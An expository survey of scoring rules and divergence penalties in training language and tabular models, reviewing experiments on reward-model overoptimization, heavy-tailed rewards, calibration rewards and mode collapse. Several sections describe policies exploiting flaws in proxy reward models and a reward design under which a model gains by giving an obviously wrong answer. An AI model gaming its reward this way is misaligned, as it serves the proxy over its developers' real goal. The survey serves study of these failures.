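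### Scores for tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network, trained in advance on many datasets, that can fill in a missing column of a new table after seeing some complete rows. Models such as TabPFN forecast a full distribution for each missing number, but most benchmarks assess only the distribution's average. *ScoringBench* (2026) evaluates the whole distribution with a range of proper scores, and the model rankings depend on which score is used. It recommends reporting the size of the score differences as well as the ranks, which would help reveal a rare but very large miss that averaged ranks can hide.

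Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, used this benchmark to study scores as training objectives. Many of their experiments used a family called energy scores. For a forecast from which X and X′ are independent draws, the score is

E|X − y|^β − ½E|X − X′|^β.

At β = 1 this is the CRPS, and a larger β gives more weight to large errors. In an example adapted from the paper, one model is off by 0.1 everywhere, while another is exactly right except in one fifteenth of cases, where it is off by 2. If both give single-number forecasts, their average scores at β = 0.2 are 0.63 and 0.08, so the model with rare large errors ranks higher. At β = 2 the scores are 0.01 and 0.27, and the ranking reverses. The change happens at about β = 0.9.

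Landsgesell and colleagues found that training a model on the score used to evaluate it did not always give the best result. They continued training TabPFN with different objectives and evaluated each version on many scores. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value of β they tested, while versions trained with larger values were not consistently the best even on the score they were trained on. Training on squared error reduced the typical error of the average forecast by about 1%, but some density-based scores improved less or got worse.

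One possible reason is that emphasizing large errors makes the training signal noisier when data are limited, because a few extreme cases dominate each update. The experiments didn't isolate the cause, and settings such as training length could also matter. They do show that the best score for training a model need not be the best one for judging it. A developer who cares about rare large errors should still count them in the evaluation, even if a less sensitive score trains the better model.

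### Language models that state probabilities

Language models normally learn from the log score of each next token. *ScoringBench* cites work by Shao and colleagues (2024) in which training with other strictly proper scores improved the generated text. Language models can also state probabilities for future events, and evaluators can score these like any other forecasts. As in FluSight, a stated probability of 0% or 100% can produce an infinite log score. Evaluators can avoid this by clipping, which replaces probabilities beyond some limit with the limit itself.

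The clipping level can determine which model scores better. Suppose two models forecast many events that each have a true probability of 1%. One model always forecasts 0% and the other always forecasts 3%. The table shows how far each model's expected penalty is above the minimum.

| Score | Model that says 0% | Model that says 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Log, no clipping | infinite | 0.0092 |
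| Log, clipped at 0.1% | 0.0141 | 0.0092 |
| Log, clipped at 1% | 0 | 0.0092 |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, clipping forecasts at 1% turns a forecast of zero into a perfect one. A leaderboard that uses the log score is therefore hard to interpret unless it reports the clipping level. The Brier score needs no clipping, but it can rank a model that rules out the event above one that exaggerates the risk.

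Developers can use the same scores as rewards. If a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, its stated confidence has no effect on the reward, and nothing discourages overconfidence. Subtracting a Brier penalty changes this. For an answer with probability p of being correct and a stated confidence q, the expected reward becomes

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

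The reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

A log penalty of the same weight also makes honest confidence optimal, but it can distort the choice of answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for giving it with honest confidence is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%. An obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives a reward of zero. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct would average −0.19 for giving it honestly, so the obviously wrong answer has the higher expected reward. Reducing the weight of the log penalty to one tenth leaves this incentive only when the best answer has less than about one chance in 8,100 of being correct. Fixing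 the answer first and rewarding only the confidence removes the incentive.

The log penalty's sensitivity to underestimated rare events is still useful against extreme overconfidence. If a model is correct 60% of the time when it says 90%, its expected loss from overconfidence is 0.09 under the Brier penalty and 0.31 under the log penalty, so both clearly encourage more caution. If it is correct 99% of the time when it says 99.9999%, the loss is 0.0001 under the Brier penalty and 0.08 under the log penalty, so the Brier penalty gives it almost no incentive to change.

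However, the log penalty's incentive comes from rare events. In the second case, the penalty is almost zero on 99 answers in 100 and 13.8 on the other, which makes the training signal noisy. Clipping the stated probability at 99.9% limits the penalty to 6.9, but it also removes any incentive for the model to distinguish a 99.9% chance of being correct from certainty.

Evaluators can check small probabilities without choosing a scoring rule. They can use a measure such as the occurrence ratio, which compares how many events happened with how many were expected. If a model gives 2,000 unrelated events a probability of 0.5% each, about 10 should happen. If 30 happen, the model has underestimated the risk by a factor of about three. At 0.01% each, only 0.2 events would be expected, which is too few for a useful check.

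## Experiments with heavy-tailed rewards

In theory, a reverse KL penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, while chi-squared and higher-order Rényi penalties limit the damage. Testing this requires a gold reward that isn't used in training. Most experiments use a larger reward model, and a few use questions whose answers a program can check.

### Gold reward that rises and then falls

Later experiments follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward rose like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined.

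The curve for reinforcement learning has the form

gain in gold reward = d · (a − b log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, the gain returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL at which it peaked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO. That paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward.

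Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, but stopping training earlier would have done about as well. They did not deliberately make the rewards heavy-tailed, so a rise and fall in gold reward is not by itself evidence of a heavy tail.

### Rewards raised to a power

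Zhang and colleagues varied the reward's tail and the divergence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on conversations, then trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A proxy reward model with 0.5 billion parameters scored four answers to each prompt. Every ten steps, a stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters scored answers to 128 held-out prompts to provide the gold reward.

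Open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but stretches the extremes. At the eighth power, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. If the original tail falls like a bell curve's, with exponent θ = 2, the eighth power reduces θ to ¼. The researchers combined each power with Rényi penalties of order 1 (reverse KL) to 10, all with β = 1.

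Under reverse KL, the gold reward rose and then collapsed at powers 6, 8 and 10, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Under orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. In plots of gold reward against proxy reward, only the KL curves turned down beyond a certain point.

The same pattern appeared when a policy learned to exploit real flaws in a reward model. Under reverse KL, the exploited model's reward kept rising while an independent reward model's score rose and then fell. Under orders 2 and 4, the independent score levelled off. In one respect this is better evidence than the power experiments, because nobody had altered the rewards to create a heavy tail.

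### Other explanations for the collapse

The same β gives a stronger penalty at higher orders, especially for concentrated changes. The earlier policy that raises a catastrophic answer's probability from one in a million to 1.2% has a Rényi divergence from the reference of 0.1 at order 1, 5.0 at order 2 and 8.9 at order 10. At β = 1, the higher orders therefore penalize it 50 to 90 times as heavily as order 1 does. For best-of-100, the divergence rises only from 3.6 at order 1 to 4.4 at order 10. Higher orders are supposed to penalize concentrated changes more, but a stronger KL penalty might also have prevented the collapse. The experiment didn't test this, because β was 1 in every run.

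Comparing runs at equal proxy reward would help. The plots of gold against proxy reward partly do this, but a curve that never turns down is informative only if it extends past the proxy reward at which the KL curve turns down. Otherwise, the higher-order penalties may just have stopped the policy at a lower proxy reward.

Raising rewards to a power also changes the rest of the distribution, not only the tail. To show how heavy the tails became at the eighth power, Zhang and colleagues report the average of e^(−0.4r), which depends mostly on the lowest rewards. For the original rewards in the KL run, this average and its rate of change are consistent only if nearly all the rewards were close to −1.5, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.25. The eighth power spreads out the lowest rewards in such a distribution and compresses the highest, turning −1.7 into −70 but leaving −1 unchanged.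 If these figures are typical of the runs, the heavy tail it produced consisted of very low rewards, whereas the theory of catastrophic Goodhart concerns very high ones.

Differences between ordinary rewards grow too. Rewards of −1.5 and −1.4 become −25.6 and −14.8, so the gap between them grows about a hundredfold while β stays the same. This in effect makes the penalty about a hundred times weaker, which could allow overoptimization even without a heavy tail.

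GRPO usually removes changes in reward scale by dividing the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. With four answers per prompt, however, this step also keeps every standardized reward below about 1.8, however extreme the original reward. If the runs included this step, the policy was never trained on the extreme rewards at full size. If they omitted it, the penalty became much weaker as the power rose. Either way, the effect of the tail is hard to isolate.

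As a robustness check, the researchers added heavy-tailed noise to the reward instead of raising it to a power. The gold reward again levelled off, but they list runs only for orders 2 to 10, with no KL run for comparison. The noise averaged zero for every answer, so the policy had nothing to gain by exploiting it. The check therefore tests whether training can cope with noisy rewards, which is a different problem from a policy exploiting a flawed reward.

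The number of samples also limits the conclusions. With a batch size of eight and four answers per prompt, 1,500 steps produce at most 48,000 answers, too few to show what happens when one answer in a million has an extreme reward. The researchers also estimated the divergences on only 16 prompts, so they could easily have missed rare, large density ratios.

Finally, the gold reward also comes from a model, and no human judged the answers. If the proxy and gold models share a flaw, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores. A fall in gold reward therefore indicates a problem more reliably than a steady gold reward rules one out.

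### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues compared chi-squared preference optimization with DPO on a standard summarization dataset, without making the rewards heavy-tailed. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table gives the average win rate over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared preference optimization | DPO |
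|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between DPO and the chi-squared method is well within the margin of error. The chi-squared method does much better than DPO when training runs longer or β is smaller. In a two-pass run, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while the chi-squared method kept improving before levelling off.

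Here too, the same β constrains the two methods differently, because the chi-squared method adds a chi-squared term to DPO's reverse KL penalty and is therefore always at least as strict. Huang and colleagues found that the chi-squared method's policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL. DPO at β = 0.005 might therefore be more comparable to the chi-squared method at an even smaller β.

In this experiment, the chi-squared method is much less sensitive to poor settings, which is valuable when developers have no reliable gold reward for choosing β or deciding when to stop. The best win rates for the two methods are almost the same, so the experiment doesn't show that chi-squared gives a better model when both are well tuned.

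### Wasserstein and other penalties in training

A later experiment gave mixed results for chi-squared. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared seven penalties in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained Gemma-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, to write summaries and hold conversations. They tuned β separately for each penalty, which avoids the problem of comparing divergences at equal β.

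The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model to the one trained with reverse KL. The last column gives the dialogue models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 also graded.

| Penalty | Wins on summaries | Wins on dialogue | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | – | – | 4.00 |
| Forward KL | 4% | 56% | 4.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20% | 42% | 4.20 |
| α-divergence at ½, a multiple of squared Hellinger | 30% | 52% | 4.26 |
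| Total variation | 5% | 38% | 4.07 |
| Chi-squared | 54% | 34% | 4.14 |
| Wasserstein | 61% | 62% | 4.27 |

Chi-squared did slightly better than reverse KL on summaries and much worse on dialogue, yet its dialogue model scored higher on MT-Bench. These results suggest that any advantage of chi-squared depends on the task and the judge. They are not a direct replication of Huang and colleagues, who used a different training method and combined chi-squared with reverse KL.

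The low scores for some penalties may come from the implementation. Na and colleagues write each f-divergence as a penalty on the sampled token, β · f(w)/w, where w is the policy's probability for the token divided by the reference's. For reverse KL, this is β log w. If the policy gives a token half the probability that the reference does, the penalty is negative, so training pushes the probability back up.

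For forward KL, the formula gives −β · (log w)/w, which is a positive penalty of 1.4β for the same token. An algorithm that treats this penalty as part of the reward would push the token's probability further below the reference. The formulas for chi-squared and total variation also penalize tokens that have become rarer. If the training code follows these formulas, the table is weak evidence of how well those divergences work with correct gradients.

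The Wasserstein penalty avoids this problem because its adjustment for each token follows the gradient of the distance. It measures how far apart two tokens are by the distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model. Replacing "cat" with "kitten" therefore incurs a smaller penalty than replacing it with "table".

The advantage of Wasserstein over reverse KL was smaller in other models. Wasserstein won 56% of comparisons on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and 53% on a Gemma model with 7 billion. In the main tests, GPT-4 judged 50 prompts in each of five rounds. If it judged the Gemma model on the same number, the 53% result could be due to chance. On programming problems, 8.8% of first attempts were correct with Wasserstein and 8.3% with reverse KL.

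It is also unclear whether the distance itself explains the gains. Calculating Wasserstein distance exactly is too slow for a large vocabulary, so the method uses an approximation that improves with more steps. The win rate on summaries was 33% with five steps, 61% with ten and 54% with thirty. If a more accurate distance explained the gains, thirty steps should have done at least as well as ten. The Wasserstein and KL penalties also had a correlation of 0.92 during training, so they gave mostly the same information about how far the policy had moved.

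None of these tests measures rare harmful answers, and a small distance between two tokens' embeddings doesn't guarantee that swapping them is harmless.

### Wasserstein distance in best-of-n

A penalty can also guide the choice among answers that a model has already produced. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, modify best-of-n to pick the answer with the highest value of

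reward + β · average similarity to the sampled answers.

The second term comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the answer most similar on average to the rest of the sample. With this term, an unusual answer needs a higher reward to be chosen.

This term is a Wasserstein penalty. If a policy always gives answer y, the only way to turn the sample into that policy is to move all the probability to y, so the Wasserstein distance is the average distance from the sampled answers to y. If distance is defined as negative similarity, minimizing this average is the same as maximizing average similarity to y.

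Jinnai and colleagues tested the rule on general instructions and on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 128 answers per prompt. They used three reward models as proxies and Eurus, a more accurate reward model, as the gold reward. On the general instructions, the proxies' rank correlations with Eurus were only 0.32 to 0.40. In most settings, the new rule chose answers with lower proxy rewards and higher gold rewards than best-of-n did.

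The researchers used the gold reward to choose β on a separate set of prompts, which developers can't do if they have no gold reward. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the proxy and the task. But tuning on as few as ten prompts was enough to beat best-of-n.

Replacing the similarity term with a KL penalty did not improve on best-of-n in most cases. For a policy that always gives answer y, reverse KL is −log π_ref(y), which tends to grow with the answer's length. Across 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors, the reported values ranged from 627 to 5,870. This penalty favours short, predictable wording and treats "I will" and "I'll" as entirely different outcomes. That KL failed in this selection rule doesn't show that it would fail in training, where a policy can spread its probability over many ways of phrasing an answer.

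### Adapting the penalty to each prompt

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that no single penalty suits every prompt. Their method samples n answers, estimates the shape of the reward distribution's upper tail, and uses the estimate to choose a penalty between reverse KL and chi-squared.

The penalty is the Tsallis divergence of order α,

(Σ π^α · π_ref^(1−α) − 1) / (α − 1),

which approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1 and equals chi-squared at α = 2. It is an increasing function of the Rényi divergence of the same order. Given rewards between 0 and 1, the method samples one of the n answers with probability proportional to

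(1 + (α − 1) · r/λ)^(1/(α−1)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 has 148 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.5 as α approaches 1. The ratio is 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

The argument for adapting α uses a bound on regret, the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one used. Three parts of the bound depend on the selection rule: the error from having only n samples; the gain in proxy reward, which lowers the bound; and the chi-squared limit on the proxy's average error, which loosens as the rule concentrates on fewer answers.

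Hsu and colleagues assume that a reward falls within u of the maximum with probability u^(1/κ). If κ is large, many answers are already near the top, so selecting more aggressively gains little and adds risk, and they recommend α close to 2. If κ is small, good answers are rare and only aggressive selection will find them, so they recommend α close to 1.

They call a large κ a "heavy tail", but this has little to do with the usual meaning. At κ = 4, 56% of answers have a reward within 0.1 of the maximum, compared with one in 10,000 at κ = ¼. In the theory of catastrophic Goodhart, the danger comes from rare, enormous rewards. Here no reward exceeds 1, and a heavy tail means that many rewards are close to 1. Results for one kind of tail therefore don't apply to the other.

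To estimate κ, the method uses the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extremes. It takes the K highest rewards and averages

log((1 − c) / (1 − r)),

where r is each of those rewards and c is the next highest reward after them. If c is 0.8, a reward of 0.98 contributes log(0.2/0.02), or 2.3. The order is then α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀). In most of the experiments, κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts, so about half the prompts get an order above 1.5. The estimates are noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

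For any α above 1, the selection rule normalizes the probabilities incorrectly. The exact optimum under the penalty adds a constant to the reward so that the probabilities sum to one, but the rule divides the weights by their total. At α = 2, this is equivalent to increasing λ by the average reward. Suppose two equally likely answers have rewards of 1 and 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the exact optimum under chi-squared always picks the better answer, while the rule picks it only 65% of the time. However small λ is, the rule never gives the better answer more than twice the other's weight.

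When most rewards are near 1, the chi-squared rule behaves as if λ were larger by almost 1. The regret argument therefore compares a weak KL penalty with a much stronger chi-squared penalty, and part of the apparent safety of chi-squared comes from that difference in strength.

Hsu and colleagues ran experiments on grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in college mathematics and chemistry. For each, they tried three language models with four proxy reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. True reward was the share of correct answers, so these results don't depend on a gold model. A fourth test used general instructions and a reward model trained on human preferences.

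As the number of samples grew, the true reward under best-of-n and the KL rule often peaked and then declined. The chi-squared rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early, as expected given its limited weights. The adaptive rule often reached a higher true reward than either. It was clearly ahead on competition mathematics with Mistral-7B and one of the proxies, but in other combinations it only matched best-of-n or the chi-squared rule.

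The mathematics results are good evidence that a rule between the two extremes can improve accuracy. It is less clear that the improvement comes from adapting α to each prompt, because a fixed α of about 1.5 would also lie between the extremes. Hsu and colleagues found that intermediate values of κ₀ did best on grade-school mathematics, but changing κ₀ shifts α for every prompt at once. Comparing the adaptive rule with the best fixed α, with λ tuned separately for each, would isolate the benefit of estimating the tail.

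## Experiments on forward and reverse KL: which rare behaviours survive training

Training can remove useful rare behaviours as well as make dangerous ones more common. A solution method that the reference policy uses once in twenty attempts may be the only one that works on some problems. In theory, forward KL penalizes the removal of such a method more heavily than reverse KL does, and the results of several experiments are consistent with this. In many of these experiments, however, the methods compared also differ in training data or penalty strength.

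### One attempt and many attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running a database query. A correct answer usually earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. The policy has no learned reward model to exploit, so the main concern is which behaviours it loses during training.

Researchers measure this with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 can rise while Pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 100% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average Pass@1 rises from 20% to 50%, but average Pass@8 falls from 83% to 50%. Pass@k at a large k, like the coverage profile, shows losses that don't appear in Pass@1.

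### Rehearsing mastered problems

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues use a divergence to keep training the model on problems it can already solve. Before training, the reference model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for one model) count as mastered. On these, training ignores the reward and only minimizes a divergence from the reference, using correct answers the reference gave earlier. On the other problems, training maximizes the reward with no divergence penalty. With forward KL, training on the mastered problems amounts to supervised training on the model's own earlier correct answers.

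The researchers used a dataset called Bird to train Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries. They then tested it on Bird, a second query dataset called Spider, and mathematics, which was not part of the training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The mathematics column averages six tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. GRPO and its variant DAPO ran without a penalty.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
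|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL, all problems | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL, mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, mastered problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, every trained model beat the reference with one attempt but fell below it with 16, and forward and reverse KL performed almost equally. Forward KL outperformed reverse KL on Spider and in mathematics, where reverse KL did worse than no penalty.

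Effects were smaller in other models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics raised its average score with many attempts from 65.4% to 67.7% under GRPO, 68.0% under reverse KL, 70.4% under forward KL and 70.7% under Jensen–Shannon. Its average accuracy on single attempts rose from 22% to between 41% and 42% under all four methods. On a 32-billion-parameter query model, GRPO lowered Pass@16 on Bird from 79.8% to 78.8%, while Jensen–Shannon raised it to 81.9%. That comparison did not include reverse KL.

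To test diversity more directly, Li and colleagues built a model that wrote queries in five distinct styles and sampled 32 answers per question. After training with reverse KL, the model wrote most answers in the same style. Forward KL preserved much more of the variety.

They also took the problems that the Llama reference had solved at least once in eight attempts, and checked how many each trained model could still solve. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty solved only about 85% of them. The reverse KL models lost problems mainly on Spider and retained more on Bird. The shortfall overstates forgetting, because the reference itself would fail some of these problems if given eight new attempts. If it solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it has only a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight.

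### Which part of the method helps

The reverse KL penalty covered every training problem, while the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties covered only the mastered ones. The rehearsal data also contained only correct answers, whereas reverse KL acted on whatever the policy produced. No run applied reverse KL to the mastered problems alone, so these experiments do not separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of the data.

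The α-divergences provide a partial control because all the runs with them used the same split between mastered and other problems. In the paper's notation, this family goes from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. On Spider, Pass@16 rose steadily from 80.1% at α = 0.2 to 82.5% at 0.5, 83.6% at 0.8 and 85.7% under forward KL, which is good evidence that the divergence matters.

In mathematics, the split seems to matter more. The average was 57.9% at α = 0.2, compared with 48.5% for reverse KL on all problems and 61.0% for forward KL. With the split, a divergence fairly close to reverse KL therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the two directions of KL.

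The split also affects the balance between old and new skills. When the researchers applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every training problem as well as the reward, Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the reference's 75.0%, but success with one attempt fell from 62.8% to 57.4%. At the other extreme, they counted a problem as mastered only if the reference solved it all eight times. This left 8% of the problems for rehearsal, yet Pass@16 was 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider, well above the runs without a penalty.

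The Jensen–Shannon penalty also had a larger coefficient, 0.2 compared with 0.01 for either direction of KL. With a coefficient of 0.01, Jensen–Shannon scored 80.8% on Spider with 16 attempts, almost the same as GRPO with no penalty.

### An experiment that favours reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reverse KL worked better. In its method, the penalty on each token includes the log density ratios of all later tokens as well as its own, because an early token can commit the policy to a line of reasoning that the reference would rarely produce.

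The researchers compared the two directions on Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, after training it on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over six mathematics tests, Pass@16 was 52.4% with reverse KL and 47.8% with forward KL, using the k3 estimator for both. Ordinary GRPO with no penalty reached 49.5%. The results varied between tests. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, forward KL led by 19% to 12%, but with 30 problems that is a difference of about two problems. When the researchers subtracted an average penalty from each token's penalty, the overall gap shrank from 4.6 percentage points to 1.5 (47.9% against 46.4%).

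Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps the policy more random than is useful for mathematics. Another possible reason is that they estimated forward KL from the policy's own answers. As with the dropped token earlier, these answers will almost never include a solution method that the policy has nearly stopped using, so the penalty can't restore it. Li and colleagues instead sampled answers from the reference, which would include the method as often as before training.

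Both papers report success with many attempts, so their measures don't explain the disagreement. Their tasks explain more of it. Yao and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, while the other paper's clearest gains from forward KL were on tasks outside its training data. On Bird, where training and testing matched, forward and reverse KL tied. The papers also differed in which answers the forward KL penalty covered, with Yao and colleagues applying it to both correct and incorrect answers.

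How a KL penalty is implemented can matter more than its direction. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, average Pass@16 was 61.8% with the usual reverse KL penalty, 64.6% with no penalty and 72.6% with the new method, which also uses reverse KL. But on a 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty scored slightly higher than the new method, 68.3% to 66.6%. Subtracting the KL from the reward before GRPO standardized it made training collapse at all three model sizes.

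### What the optimal policy keeps

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that reverse KL prevents mode collapse because its optimal policy never reduces an answer's probability to zero. But the remaining probability can be far too small to matter.

The optimal policy under reverse KL also preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers, as an earlier section explained. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the same is true under forward KL. If the reference policy uses algebra for 95% of its correct answers and geometry for 5%, the optimal policy does too. A model that has lost geometry is therefore not at the optimum under either penalty. This supports Kruszewski and colleagues' argument that the loss comes from the path training takes.

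Both penalties also cost some accuracy. If the reference is correct with probability q, the optimal policy is correct with probability

½ · [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)]

under forward KL, and

q · e^(1/β) / (q · e^(1/β) + 1 − q)

under reverse KL. The table applies these formulas to a reference that is correct 10% of the time.

| Penalty weight β | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 23% |
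| 0.1 | 91% | 99.96% |
| 0.01 | 99.1% | almost 100% |

With a weak penalty, forward KL loses more accuracy than reverse KL because it also keeps probability on the reference's wrong answers. But the loss is under one percentage point at β = 0.01, the weight Yao and colleagues used for their main method. Their objective was not identical to this one, but the calculation suggests that the optimum alone doesn't explain why forward KL did worse.

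A theorem in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. The paper treats a strategy as a group of answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, and finds that these groups roughly match recognizable solution methods. It proves that, under either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty, the optimal policy gives nearly all the probability to one strategy if that strategy's average reward exceeds every other's by a large enough margin relative to β.

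For example, suppose the reference uses two strategies equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. The table shows how often the optimal policy uses the weaker strategy.

| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 29% | 4.8% |
| Reverse KL | 27% | 0.005% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4.9% | less than one in a billion |

A large enough reward gap suppresses the weaker strategy under all three penalties. To reduce it to 1%, the gap must be about 1.8 times β under Jensen–Shannon, 4.6 times β under reverse KL and 50 times β under forward KL. Jensen–Shannon therefore protects a weaker strategy least at equal β, which fits the finding that it needed a much larger coefficient than forward KL to preserve performance on Spider.

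The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the policy can learn. In the strategy calculation, the policy chooses how often to use each strategy but can't improve any strategy's success rate. If it can also learn to avoid each strategy's mistakes, the result for individual answers applies, and the weaker strategy's share falls only to 47% as β goes to zero. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

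Huang, Xu and Li found that accuracy could drop abruptly late in training with or without a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3-4B averaged 43% with GRPO, 43% with GRPO and KL, and 40% with GRPO and Jensen–Shannon. Their own method reached 57%. It gives the model hints that name four solution strategies for each training problem, and adds a penalty when any of the four lags behind. This penalty is a forward KL from an equal split among the strategies to a distribution based on how much each has grown. Without it, the hints brought little or no improvement.

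The evidence for collapse is stronger than Huang, Xu and Li's explanation of it. They argue that accurate reasoning requires many strategies, so concentrating on one must eventually reduce accuracy. But a policy could use just one strategy per problem and still be accurate if it chose a good one each time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the policy's probability of producing it. Training must hold this divisor fixed when computing the gradient, because otherwise the probabilities cancel and every policy that can produce all the outcomes has the same expected reward. With the divisor fixed, training in effect maximizes Σ r(o) log p(o), where r(o) is the reward for outcome o and p(o) is its probability,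 which is equivalent to minimizing forward KL from a distribution proportional to reward. Algebra and geometry would then become equally common if they were equally successful, instead of staying at 95% and 5%.

### Forgetting an earlier skill

The direction of KL can appear to have the opposite effect when a model learns a second task. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that mixes an old behaviour, with weight w, and a new one. If the two never produce the same output, forward KL from the new data to the model is

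log(1/(1 − w)) + error on the new behaviour.

The first term is 0.69 at w = ½ and falls to zero as w approaches zero. Training on new data alone therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. Reverse KL to an equal mix of the two behaviours is lowest at w = ½.

This comparison changes both the target and the direction of the KL. Forward KL to the same half-and-half target would also be lowest at w = ½, and would be infinite at w = 0. The theorem is therefore a reason not to train on new data alone, not a reason to avoid forward KL. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if a share λ of the training data comes from the old behaviour, forward KL training keeps w = λ. Rehearsing mastered problems works on the same principle.

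Reverse KL is vulnerable to forgetting for a different reason. The policy learns only from what it samples, and a batch may contain no example of a rare old behaviour. The paper recommends adding old examples to each batch, weighted to correct for their extra frequency. This leaves the optimum unchanged but makes training less likely to lose the behaviour by chance. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) likewise argues that online reinforcement learning, which trains on the policy's own answers, forgets less.

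*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* compares the two directions more closely. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general conversation, changing only the extra penalty. Forward KL is the sum of three parts, which measure changes in the share of correct answers, the distribution among correct answers and the distribution among incorrect ones. The researchers also tested CoKL, a method that penalizes only changes in the distribution among correct answers.

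In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means the model kept all the skill it had before conversation training, and zero means it lost as much as the model trained without a penalty. A conversation score of 100 means the model improved as much as the one trained without a penalty.

| Model size | Penalty | Mathematics kept | Conversation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Reverse KL | 68 | 85 |
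| 0.6 billion | Forward KL | 71 | 93 |
| 0.6 billion | CoKL | 72 | 101 |
| 1.7 billion | Reverse KL | 26 | 102 |
| 1.7 billion | Forward KL | 73 | 98 |
| 1.7 billion | CoKL | 75 | 101 |
| 4 billion | Reverse KL | −340 | 78 |
| 4 billion | Forward KL | 45 | 102 |
| 4 billion | CoKL | 46 | 104 |

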